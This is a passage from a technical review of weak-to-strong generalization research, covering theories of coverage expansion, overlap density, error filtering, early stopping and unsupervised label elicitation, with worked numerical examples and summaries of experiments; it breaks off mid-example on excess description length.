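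Few researchers have measured expansion since. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) computes it for a network that outlines cell nuclei in images of brain tissue. The bound on the student's error held, but at 0.32 it was nearly twice the observed error of 0.17.

People often filter weak labels by keeping only those in which the supervisor is most confident. This leaves better labels and so lowers $\alpha_i$. But as *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out, a stricter filter also shrinks the covered set and makes it less like the uncovered examples the student has to generalize to.

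### Overlap density

Lang and colleagues' theory requires correct labels near the supervisor's errors, but it doesn't describe what kind of data would provide them. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, suggest that the important examples contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor can use and a hard one that only the student can use.

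Suppose the easy pattern is the word "incredible" and the hard pattern is understated praise, such as a reviewer mentioning that they have seen the film four times. Some reviews contain both. The supervisor labels these correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from them that people who see a film four times tend to like it. The student can then judge reviews that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor would be guessing. Shin and colleagues call the share of examples with both patterns the overlap density. In their version of the theorem, the overlap examples are the correctly labelled neighbours, and the student corrects the labels of the hard-only examples.

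In real data nobody marks which examples contain which patterns, so they estimate it in two steps:

1. Treat the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only.
2. Among the rest, treat the examples whose representations are most similar to a hard-only example as overlap, and the others as easy-only.

They tested this with Qwen1.5-0.5B as supervisor and a linear probe on Llama-3-8B as student, using 19 language datasets. They varied the share of overlap examples in the training set from 0% to 100%. The student generally improved as the share rose, from sometimes doing worse than its supervisor to coming close to the strong ceiling. But results differed by dataset, and where overlap examples were rare, a high share left little data to train on.

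Part of this improvement may come from better labels, because raising the overlap share removes hard-only examples, on which the supervisor is assumed to be unreliable. A more convincing test would be to replace overlap examples with easy-only ones whose labels are equally accurate and check whether the student still gets worse.

A simulation gives more direct support because the researchers knew which pattern each example contained. They trained on 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap examples five at a time. Most of the student's gain over its supervisor was on hard-only test examples. On easy-only examples, the student started worse than the supervisor and gradually caught up. This is what one would expect if the overlap examples taught the student the hard pattern.

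The supervisor plays a larger part in Shin and colleagues' account than in Moniri and Hassani's model, where the student already has the hard skill from pretraining. For Shin and colleagues, the student only needs to be able to represent the hard pattern, and it learns what the pattern means from the weak labels.

### Where the correct answers come from

When the SentenceBERT student corrects one of the rule's errors, the supervisor has in a sense supplied the answer, because the student learned it from the correct labels that the rule gave to similar reviews. If the rule had been wrong on most of those as well, the student would have learned the wrong answer.

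But which reviews count as similar depends on the student. The bag-of-words student had the same labels and corrected nothing. If it treats a review and its paraphrase differently whenever one contains "incredible", a correct label on one has no effect on the other. In this sense, the pretrained student's corrections came from its pretraining.

One can't split the credit for a corrected label between these two contributions, because neither corrects labels alone. With better labels, the bag-of-words student would have copied the rule more accurately, and without labels, SentenceBERT can't identify which reviews are positive. The theory gives separate numbers for the two sides, $\alpha_i$ for the supervisor's error rate and $c$ for how the data connects the supervisor's correct and wrong labels. But $c$ depends on both sides, since it changes if the supervisor makes different mistakes or if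 the student groups examples differently.

A student that treats neighbours alike will tend to adopt the majority label in a neighbourhood, whether or not it is right. This also affects whether the student learns what only the supervisor knows. If the supervisor understands a piece of slang and labels every review containing it correctly, and the student groups those reviews together, the student learns to label them correctly too. But if the supervisor is right on one review and wrong on most of its neighbours, the student will probably discard the correct label, just as it discards scattered errors elsewhere. That could be one reason why students in Goel and colleagues' experiment lost more than half of the answers that only the supervisor had right.

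### Training on easy examples only

People can often label easy examples reliably and hard ones hardly at all. One could then train a model only on the easy examples and hope that it also improves on the hard ones. This is coverage expansion with almost no label errors: the easy examples are the covered set and the hard ones the uncovered set. As $\alpha_i$ approaches 0, the bound for a fully robust student becomes

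$$\text{err}(f,y \mid T_i) \le \max\Big(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f,y \mid S_i)}{c}\Big)$$

If the student gets 2% of the easy examples wrong and $c$ is 0.5, it gets at most 4% of the hard ones wrong (ignoring $q$). If hard examples have few easy neighbours and $c$ is 0.05, the limit rises to 40%. The theory thus suggests that training on easy examples works less reliably the further the hard examples are from the easy ones.

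In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on questions of one difficulty improves performance on questions of another. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the answers of thousands of language models, and sorted each dataset into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the others. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and sometimes models scored lower than before training. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any group made almost no difference to scores on the others.

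Earlier results were more encouraging. According to Kordi and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues think part of the difference comes from how difficulty is measured, since human ratings such as school grade are only weakly related to how hard a problem is for a model. The two studies also made different comparisons. If neither easy nor hard data improves a model much, training on easy data will work about as well as training on hard data but only slightly better than no training.

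The small gains may also be partly due to the set-up. Kordi and colleagues' models, like Somerstep and colleagues' students, had already learned to follow instructions, so there was less ability left to elicit. The training groups were also small, with about 117 questions each for ARC and 76 for the smallest dataset.

Results with other training methods are mixed:

- *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method helped on the larger problems except plain supervised fine-tuning, which is the method that Kordi and colleagues used.
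- *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and a teacher model grades them word by word. Training on grade-school mathematics and training on very hard problems both helped a lot, and the final average scores were less than two points apart.
- *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted training problems into five levels of difficulty. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better than the others on test problems of every difficulty.

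The distillation result fits the view that training mainly brings out latent ability, because it seems to have mattered little which problems the student practised on. But the teacher graded the hard problems too, so the result doesn't show that correct labels on easy problems are enough.

In some cases the student needs to know what the task is more than it needs labelled neighbours. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find violations of coding rules that software can check automatically, and tested it on rules that are harder to check. This worked when each prompt described the rule in question. When the researchers used the same 50,000 training examples with a general request to find quality problems, the model found none of the violations of the harder rules. (The scoring was strict and gave credit only for the right kind of violation, which is difficult for a model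 that hasn't seen the rule.)

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model groups examples by something other than truth. For one method, they fitted a linear probe to Llama 3.1 8B using correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used the probe to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. They gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with it. The most salient features made the methods they tested less accurate. On statements by politicians and other public figures, most methods picked up the statement's political leaning even when prompted to judge whether it was true. Combining several methods helped only partly.

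In Lang and colleagues' terms, hard true statements in these tests were closer to other statements with the same political leaning than to easy true statements. A student can therefore fit every easy label, give similar answers to similar statements, and still be wrong on the hard ones.

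## Gains from filtering the supervisor's errors

A student can beat its supervisor even if the supervisor has no unique knowledge and the student learned nothing relevant in pretraining. Suppose the correct answers lie on a straight line and the weak labels are scattered around it. A student that can only fit straight lines can't reproduce the scatter, so it fits a line through the middle of the labels, which will usually be closer to the truth than the labels are. It can estimate the slope from the labels alone.

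Similarly, in Lang and colleagues' theory, a student that treats neighbouring inputs alike can't copy an isolated error without getting the neighbours wrong too. Other theories calculate how much the student gains by failing to copy the supervisor, and some of them don't involve pretraining.

### The part of the error that the student can't represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks where the answer is a number and training minimizes squared error. The paper calls the trained student's remaining disagreement with its supervisor the misfit. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

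For example, suppose two film reviews are paraphrases of each other and both deserve a rating of 5 out of 10, so the correct answers form the vector (5, 5). The supervisor's ratings are (9, 3). The student's representation doesn't distinguish paraphrases, so the student can only give answers of the form $(a, a)$, which make up a diagonal line in the plane. Training finds the point on this line closest to (9, 3), which is (6, 6), the projection of the supervisor's answers onto the line.

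| Comparison | Difference | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and truth | (4, −2) | 10 |
| Student and truth | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Student and supervisor (misfit) | (−3, 3) | 9 |

The supervisor's error, (4, −2), is the sum of (1, 1) and (3, −3). The student copied the first part because it can represent a mistake that raises both ratings by 1. It couldn't copy the second part, which raises one rating and lowers the other by the same amount. The supervisor's mean squared error of 10 therefore splits into the 1 that the student copied and the 9 that it filtered out.

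The general proof follows the same picture. Let $w$, $s$ and $y$ be the answers of the supervisor, the trained student and the truth on all inputs, and let $V$ be the set of all answers that the student could give. Then

$$\|w-y\|^2 = \|w-s\|^2 + \|s-y\|^2 + 2\langle w-s,\; s-y\rangle$$

1. Training makes $s$ the point in $V$ closest to $w$.
2. Assume that $V$ contains the truth, $y$, and that $V$ is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. A small step from $s$ towards $y$ then stays inside $V$.
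3. Such a step can't bring the student closer to $w$, since $s$ is already the closest point. If the last term in the equation were negative, the step would do exactly that, so the term must be zero or positive.
4. Dropping the last term leaves

$$\underbrace{\|s-y\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} \le \underbrace{\|w-y\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} - \underbrace{\|w-s\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The convexity assumption holds if training adjusts only a linear output layer on top of a frozen network. The supervisor's answers can be anything.

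In simulations, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. Charikar and colleagues also tested the result on real molecules, with a 12-layer network as the student and much smaller, briefly pretrained networks as supervisors. The gain and the misfit matched less closely there. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the gain was smaller than the misfit with all eight supervisors. The shortfall ranged from 0.04 to 0.17, while the students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24.

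The theorem covers squared error, not the share of questions a model gets right. A student that raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.4 has a smaller squared error but still gets the question wrong.

### When the student filters out knowledge

If $V$ doesn't contain the truth, the student can be less accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the two reviews aren't quite paraphrases and deserve ratings of 7 and 3. The supervisor still gives (9, 3) and the student still learns (6, 6), so the misfit is still 9. But the supervisor's mean squared error is now 2 and the student's is 5. The supervisor's ratings reflected a real difference between the reviews, which the student couldn't represent. An experimenter who saw only the weak labels and the student's answers couldn't tell this case from the first one.

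Charikar and colleagues produced the same effect in their simulations by swapping the two models. When the model with the better representation supervised the other, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, rather than how much better. They also reversed the models unintentionally when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The two-layer supervisor then learned a better representation than its eight-layer student, and the student did worse than the supervisor.

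If the best answers in $V$ are a squared distance $\varepsilon$ from the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This term can be large compared with $\varepsilon$. For example, when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1.

The theorem comes close to assuming latent ability, because it requires that the correct answers be a simple function of features the student already has. For a language model, those features come from pretraining. Charikar and colleagues similarly suggest that the supervisors with the largest misfit best elicit what the strong model already knows.

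However, a student may be able to express the correct answers without already knowing them. The student that draws straight lines can express every slope, but it has no prior knowledge of which slope is correct. A wide enough network with random weights can also express a great many functions, so one can use it to test whether the gain survives when the student's features are unrelated to the task.

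### Random features and early stopping

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even when the student's only advantage is having more units. Both are two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer, so training adjusts only the output layer.

Such a student is wide enough to copy its supervisor almost perfectly, so the filter can't be its representation. Instead, the experimenter stops training early. Gradient descent learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. After training for a time $t$, a very wide student that starts from zero has learned a share

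$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of the $i$-th pattern in its supervisor's answers, where $\psi_i$ is the speed at which it learns that pattern. In these networks, smooth and simple patterns have the highest speeds.

Suppose the truth is a single simple pattern of size 1, and the supervisor's answers contain 0.9 of it plus 0.3 of an intricate pattern that shouldn't be there. The supervisor's squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.10$. If the student learns the simple pattern at speed 1 and the intricate one at speed 0.01, its training goes like this:

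| Training time | Simple pattern (truth: 1) | Intricate pattern (truth: 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.100 |

At time 8 the student's error is about a ninth of its supervisor's. By time 1,000 it has become a copy.

The best error, 0.011, is close to the square of the supervisor's error, 0.10, because that square is what remains when a student filters out all the spurious patterns. A supervisor that does as well as its limited features allow, with squared error $\varepsilon$, falls short of the true pattern by exactly $\varepsilon$. This shortfall contributes only $\varepsilon^2$ to the squared error, and spurious patterns contribute the rest.

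Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that when the truth is a single pattern of fixed complexity, stopping the student's training at the right time makes its error scale as the square of the supervisor's. Medvedev and colleagues had already proved that no stopping time can beat this rate if the student starts from zero. A student that starts near the right answer may be below this limit before training. Oliveira and Paquette derive their results from formulas that approximate the networks and agree closely with simulations.

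Real tasks are likely to combine several patterns, and the best stopping time for one may be wrong for another. In one example, the truth has a large simple part and a small complex part. By the time the student has learned the complex part, it has also copied some of the supervisor's errors, and its error scales as the supervisor's error to the power 5/3 instead of 2. If the supervisor's error is 0.001, the student's would be 0.00001 instead of 0.000001, ignoring constants.

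If the supervisor has too few units to learn some part of the truth, the student won't learn it either, which distinguishes this explanation from the latent-ability one. In the table, all of the 0.9 comes from the supervisor, and the student contributes only its tendency to learn simple patterns first. But the supervisor's knowledge isn't unique, because the student could have learned the whole pattern from correct labels.

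### A student with no extra capacity

The student can outperform the supervisor even without a wider network. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) use the same linear model, with $p$ weights, for the supervisor and the student. Both train until they fit their labels perfectly, with no early stopping and no penalty on large weights. The supervisor learns from fewer than $p$ noisy examples, so it fits the noise along with the true pattern. The student then learns from $m$ new inputs that the supervisor labels.

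If $m$ is at least $p$, the labels determine every weight and the student is an exact copy of the supervisor. If $m$ is smaller, many sets of weights fit the labels, and training produces the smallest weights that do. These are the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the $m$-dimensional space spanned by the student's inputs. The student loses some of the truth and some of the noise, but it tends to keep more of both in directions where the inputs vary a lot.

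Whether the student beats its supervisor depends on how quickly this variation falls from one direction to the next. Let the variance in the $i$-th direction be $i^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2 and the problem is large, the student wins whenever $m$ is a fixed fraction of $p$. If $\alpha$ is between 2 and about 2.4, that fraction has to exceed a threshold, because a student with too few labels loses too much of the true signal.

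The student's improvement is striking because the two models differ only in their data, but part of it comes from making up for a badly trained supervisor. A penalty on large weights would have kept the supervisor from fitting so much noise, leaving less for the student to filter out. *What Makes a Strong Model?* also finds that a student can improve on an identical model, in this case by smoothing out noise from the supervisor's training steps.

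Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language model distillation (training one model on another's outputs) by Busbridge and colleagues (2025). They report that adding more labels from a weaker teacher eventually removed the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger. That fits a theory in which having few labels protects the student from its supervisor's errors. Under a pure elicitation account, extra labels should stop helping but do no harm.

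### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

The networks discussed so far can't learn new features. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) studies a student that can, starting from random weights. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor is a linear network that learns only the easy signals, so it has to guess when an input has only hard ones. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both.

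In a simulation, 30% of the inputs had only hard signals, and the supervisor scored 85.1%, about what one would expect if it guessed on those. What happened next depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them, including the wrong ones, and did about as well as its supervisor on new inputs.
- With 2,000 labels, it ended up more accurate than its supervisor.
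- With 20,000 labels, it soon became almost perfect on new inputs while still disagreeing with many of the weak labels. Further training made it fit more of those labels and lowered its accuracy.

For large datasets, Oh and colleagues prove that at some point early in training the student answers every training example correctly, including those with wrong labels. As in Shin and colleagues' account, the supervisor correctly labels the inputs that contain both signals, so correct labels outnumber wrong ones. At first each label has about the same influence on the student, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. Once the student fits the correct labels, they stop changing it much, and the wrong ones dominate later updates. Oh and colleagues offer this as an intuition for the student's later decline but haven't proved it.

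Another experiment used a modified version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with some digits made very faint to serve as hard signals. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000, and 0.7 points above with 2,500. The rise and fall match the theory, but results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the fall could be due to chance.

According to the theory, a student in the 2,000-label case can fit every wrong label in its training set and still avoid the supervisor's errors on new inputs. Low misfit on the training set therefore doesn't rule out filtering. Goel and colleagues' language models showed a milder version of this, repeating the supervisor's errors less often on new questions than on training questions.

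Early stopping matters for language models too. Oh and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues saw longer training hurt students on the reward-model data and on some of the language tasks. This is good evidence that students learn part of their supervisor's error late in training, though students would also get worse if the labels first elicited a latent ability and then overwrote it.

### Averaging out separate mistakes

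Errors can also cancel when labels come from many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models from scratch on records of human chess games. They limited the games to players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for a second and 1500 for a third. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500 against a chess engine, well above anyone in their training data.

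They did so only at a low temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects the players to. Near 0, it almost always plays the most common one. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest make six different blunders, 10% each. At temperature 1 the model plays the best move 40% of the time, and near 0 it plays it almost every time, as if the players had voted on the move.

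Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 a model that has learned the players' average behaviour can't beat the best of them. They also prove that a low temperature helps when a single expert makes random mistakes, and when several experts are each good at different kinds of positions. The gain in the first case comes only from filtering out mistakes, while the second also involves combining knowledge that no single player has. The chess experiment doesn't show how much filtering and combining knowledge each contributed.

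Voting fails when people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for a trap, the low-temperature model will fall for it every time. The third model didn't exceed 1500, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in its training games.

The usual weak-to-strong experiment has a single supervisor, so each question gets only one label. Correct labels can therefore form a majority only across similar questions, which is the kind of majority Lang and colleagues' theory relies on. With enough labels, even a slight majority can suffice. Wu and Sahai (2025) prove that, in a simplified model, a student can learn to classify correctly from labels that are barely better than guesses, although their student starts with better features than its supervisor.

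### Why dissimilar pairs could gain more

Filtering could also explain why Goel and colleagues found that students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. They took the result as a sign that such supervisors have more knowledge to pass on, but students also can't easily copy mistakes that are unfamiliar to them.

Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. The student uses the logo, and the supervisor uses the shape of the body. Either feature is enough to identify the make, so neither model has useful information that the other lacks. The supervisor trained on a limited number of noisy examples and learned some mistaken associations between body shapes and makes. These mistakes are unrelated to logos, so for the student the resulting errors resemble random noise and average out over many cars.

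In their mathematical version, the supervisor uses $d_w$ features and the student $d_s$, and $d_\cap$ measures how far the two sets overlap. The student trains on $N$ weak labels. The part of the supervisor's error that comes from noise in its training data is its variance. Under their assumptions, the student is left with this share of it:

$$\frac{\text{student's variance}}{\text{supervisor's variance}} = \frac{d_\cap + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_\cap)}{d_w}$$

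The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the features they share, however many weak labels it is trained on. In the supervisor's other features, the variance shrinks by a factor of $d_s/N$. With $d_w = 200$, $d_s = 100$ and 10,000 weak labels, the student keeps 6% of the supervisor's variance if the overlap is 10, and 46% if it is 90.

Dong and colleagues simulated these two overlaps. Students beat their supervisors in both cases, but they beat a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few correct labels only when the overlap was small. When the correct labels had little noise, students sometimes failed to beat their supervisors because there was little variance to remove. In a test of estimating people's ages from real photographs, the researchers kept the student fixed and tried five supervisors. PGR was again closely related to the overlap.

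So dissimilarity can correlate with gain even if no unique knowledge is transferred, and Dong and colleagues say that their theory agrees with Goel and colleagues' result. There is also a reason to prefer this explanation for the weaker correlation that remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap. When the supervisor's initial lead in accuracy is held fixed, gains differ only in the student's final accuracy relative to the supervisor's, and the student can surpass the supervisor only by correcting some of its errors.

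This doesn't settle the matter, because Dong and colleagues' measure compares the models' features while CAPA compares their mistakes, and models with different features could still make similar mistakes. Their formula also covers only errors due to noise in the supervisor's training data. If a supervisor misreads every sarcastic review because it is too small to recognize sarcasm, that error is a bias, and the formula doesn't show that the student would correct it.

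Goel and colleagues' four groups of questions could help show where the gains come from. If students less similar to the supervisor gain more because they correct more of its errors, that would support filtering or latent ability. If they gain more because they keep more of the answers that only the supervisor had right, that would support knowledge transfer.

### The reply from those who stress pretraining

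Researchers who think the gain depends on pretraining can accept all of these theorems and still argue that the tasks in them are unusually easy. In Oliveira and Paquette's model, the supervisor needs more than about $d^k$ units to learn a pattern of degree $k$ in $d$ dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, that is a million units for degree 2 and a trillion for degree 4. Random features would presumably have much more trouble capturing whether an answer to a science question is correct.

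*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes the objection precise for tasks that depend on a single hidden direction. If the task is so hard that a randomly initialized student learns essentially nothing from correct labels, the strong ceiling is worse than the weak supervisor, and the student has no gap to recover. The paper's early checkpoints that failed to beat their supervisors are consistent with this.

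However, the difficulty of such a task depends partly on the training method, since the label transformation in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also helps a learner with no useful starting point.

The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Filtering works when the student finds the truth easier to learn than its supervisor's errors, and pretraining probably makes the truth easy for a language model to learn. This is close to Burns and colleagues' idea of salience. The two sides still disagree about whether the student must already represent the concept being taught, or whether general features that make errors hard to copy are enough.

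An experiment on language models could separate these by varying the student's pretraining and the supervisor's errors independently:

1. Pretrain two models of the same size on the same text, but remove all Finnish from the text for one of them.
2. Choose a task that both can learn from enough correct labels, such as whether a Finnish sentence follows a particular grammatical rule. Check that their ceilings are similar and that only the model that has read Finnish does well with a handful of labels.
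3. Train both on weak labels, 20% of them wrong. In one version, use a real supervisor's errors. In a second, scatter the same number of errors at random. In a third, make them follow a rule that both models learn easily, such as mislabelling the longest sentences.

If the model that has never read Finnish beats the real supervisor by about as much as the model that knows Finnish does, the gain doesn't depend on latent knowledge of the task. If it gains only when the errors are random, then a model can filter random errors without relevant pretraining, but not real supervisors' errors, which are too regular. If the model that knows Finnish still gains in the third version, where the errors are easy to copy, its latent ability must do more than make errors hard to fit.

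## Experiments that remove or change the supervisor's labels

No one seems to have run the Finnish experiment, but researchers have changed the student's labels in other ways. They keep the student and the task fixed, change what the supervisor provides, and measure how much accuracy the student loses. If the student already has the ability and needs labels only to identify the task, it should do nearly as well with a few labels, another model's labels or none. It should do worse if it depends on the supervisor's knowledge.

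The simplest change is to swap one supervisor for another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained the same 14-billion-parameter student on labels from GPT-2 in one set of runs and from the larger Qwen-1.8B in another. Each cell gives the supervisor's accuracy, then the student's.

| Task | GPT-2 as supervisor | Qwen-1.8B as supervisor | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 64.7% → 77.9% | 83.8% → 88.1% | 93.4% |
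| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 64.9% → 65.9% | 78.9% → 80.9% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 67.2% → 72.0% | 79.1% → 81.4% | 89.7% |

Using the better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B, instead of GPT-2 raised the student's accuracy by 9 to 15 points. This counts against the simplest version of elicitation, in which any labels that identify the task are enough. But it doesn't show that the student learned anything new from Qwen-1.8B's labels, because GPT-2 was wrong on about a third of the items and the student may have copied more errors from it. Swapping supervisors changes the number of errors, their pattern and the supervisor's knowledge at once, so separating their effects requires other experiments.

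### No supervisor at all

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label its own training data and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It looks for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labels}\big) - I(D)$$

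The sum measures how well the model can predict each label $y_i$ when its prompt contains the other examples with their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem that are both labelled correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. If the labels track something the model understands, such as whether a solution is correct, each label helps to predict the rest. The search goes like this:

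1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the current ones, and fix any contradictions.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
4. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have a label.

The table compares Llama 3 models fine-tuned on three kinds of labels. GPT-4o is a larger model that had already been trained extensively on human feedback.

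| Task | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On these tasks, the model scored only about one point higher with correct labels than with its own. Even a perfect supervisor labelling the same items could only have given the correct labels, so this gain is close to the most any supervisor could have added. The model did worse with GPT-4o's labels than with its own, so any extra knowledge GPT-4o had didn't make up for its errors.

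Another possible explanation is that the models perform well despite wrong labels. To check this, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. In tests with many labelled examples in the prompt, the flipped labels gave substantially worse results than ICM's. This counts against error filtering as an explanation, because scattered errors should be the easiest to filter out. Perhaps a prompt holds too few examples for random errors to average out, while the model's own errors do little harm because it would have made them anyway.

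On the blog-post task, five human annotators labelled 48 training pairs, and only 53.8% of their labels were right. Prompting the model with these labels brought out much less of its ability than ICM did. However, 48 pairs labelled barely better than chance are a poor test of human supervision in general.

In a larger trial, the researchers had the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant. When scored by another Anthropic reward model, this assistant on average matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better. Good labels may therefore still have helped on those tasks.

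ICM uses no labels, but it still gets help from the prompt, which specifies what the model should judge, and from consistency rules that the researchers supply. Without these rules, the search nearly always gave every item the same label on a dataset of helpful and unhelpful replies.

The researchers also built a task on which ICM should fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and made pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", so it lacked information about the task, which a few labels might have supplied.

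*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods can work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing any labels. The most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description under that prior. EleutherAI similarly describes salience as a prior that favours the truth over the supervisor's rough heuristics. On this view, labels matter little when the prior already favours the right concept and a lot when it favours another, as with the poems.

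Besides the misleading features described earlier, Canavan and colleagues tested two other problems with training data. The first was very uneven labels, as in sets of computer command sequences of which 99% or 100% were safe. The second was a mix of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, which have no correct answer and should get middling scores. In place of ICM they used a method that needs less computation, which repeatedly prompts a model with its own previous labels and which earlier work had found about as accurate. No technique they tested was reliable on either problem, even when it had correct labels for an easier task, so the lack of labels can't be the only cause of the failures.

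### The student's own labels

A compromise is to start with the supervisor's labels and then let the student replace them. EleutherAI tried a version it calls strong-to-strong training. It trained the student on weak labels, had the student relabel the same data, and trained a fresh copy on the new labels, then repeated the relabeling and retraining once. The student was usually more accurate than its supervisor, so the new labels should have been better, but the fresh copies did not consistently improve on the first student.

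EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. But error filtering would produce much the same result. In the earlier example of the two film reviews, a second student with the same limits would fit the first student's ratings exactly, so a second round would filter out nothing. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on the student's own labels wouldn't bring out much more ability, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

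To rely more directly on the student's representation, EleutherAI also fitted probes to the untrained student's activations and dropped the 10% of weak labels that the probes disagreed with most. In another version, it replaced all the weak labels with the probes' predictions. On many datasets, both methods did worse than ordinary training. They might do better with larger students, since the confidence term of Burns and colleagues helped mainly at large sizes.

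*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* replaces only some of the labels. A classifier estimates the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. When this probability is above 0.8, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, the method beat ordinary training by about 2.5 points on each of three tasks. PGR rose from 45% to 71% on SciQ, from 18% to 41% on BoolQ, and from 21% to 45% on CosmosQA.

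So discarding weak labels can help when the student's own answer is more likely to be right. But the student also trains on the classifier's task, which uses correct answers to a different set of questions, so it gets correct labels that an ordinary weak-to-strong student never sees. One comparison run, MTL, seems to include this extra training but keep the ordinary weak labels. It accounts for 1.9 of the 2.5 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. If that reading is right, choosing between the two sources of labels added only about 0.6 to 1.6 points.

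### Very little training

Another approach keeps the labels but limits how much the student can learn from them. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

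If each parameter is a 32-bit number, 100 parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, or the answers to 3,200 yes-or-no questions, and in practice they would store far fewer. That leaves little room for a new body of knowledge, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 parameters could store 320,000 bits. Part of the early improvement may also come from learning the answer format.

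*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a way to measure how much a model learns. Suppose two people have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, and one wants to send the other the labels. A label to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. After each label, both copies train on it, so later labels should get cheaper. The excess description length (EDL) of $n$ labels is

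$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{cost of label } i \;-\; n \times \text{average cost of a new label after training}$$

Take two models that start out guessing on yes-or-no questions, so that each label costs 1 bit, and that both end up at 0.2 bits per label after 1,000 labels:

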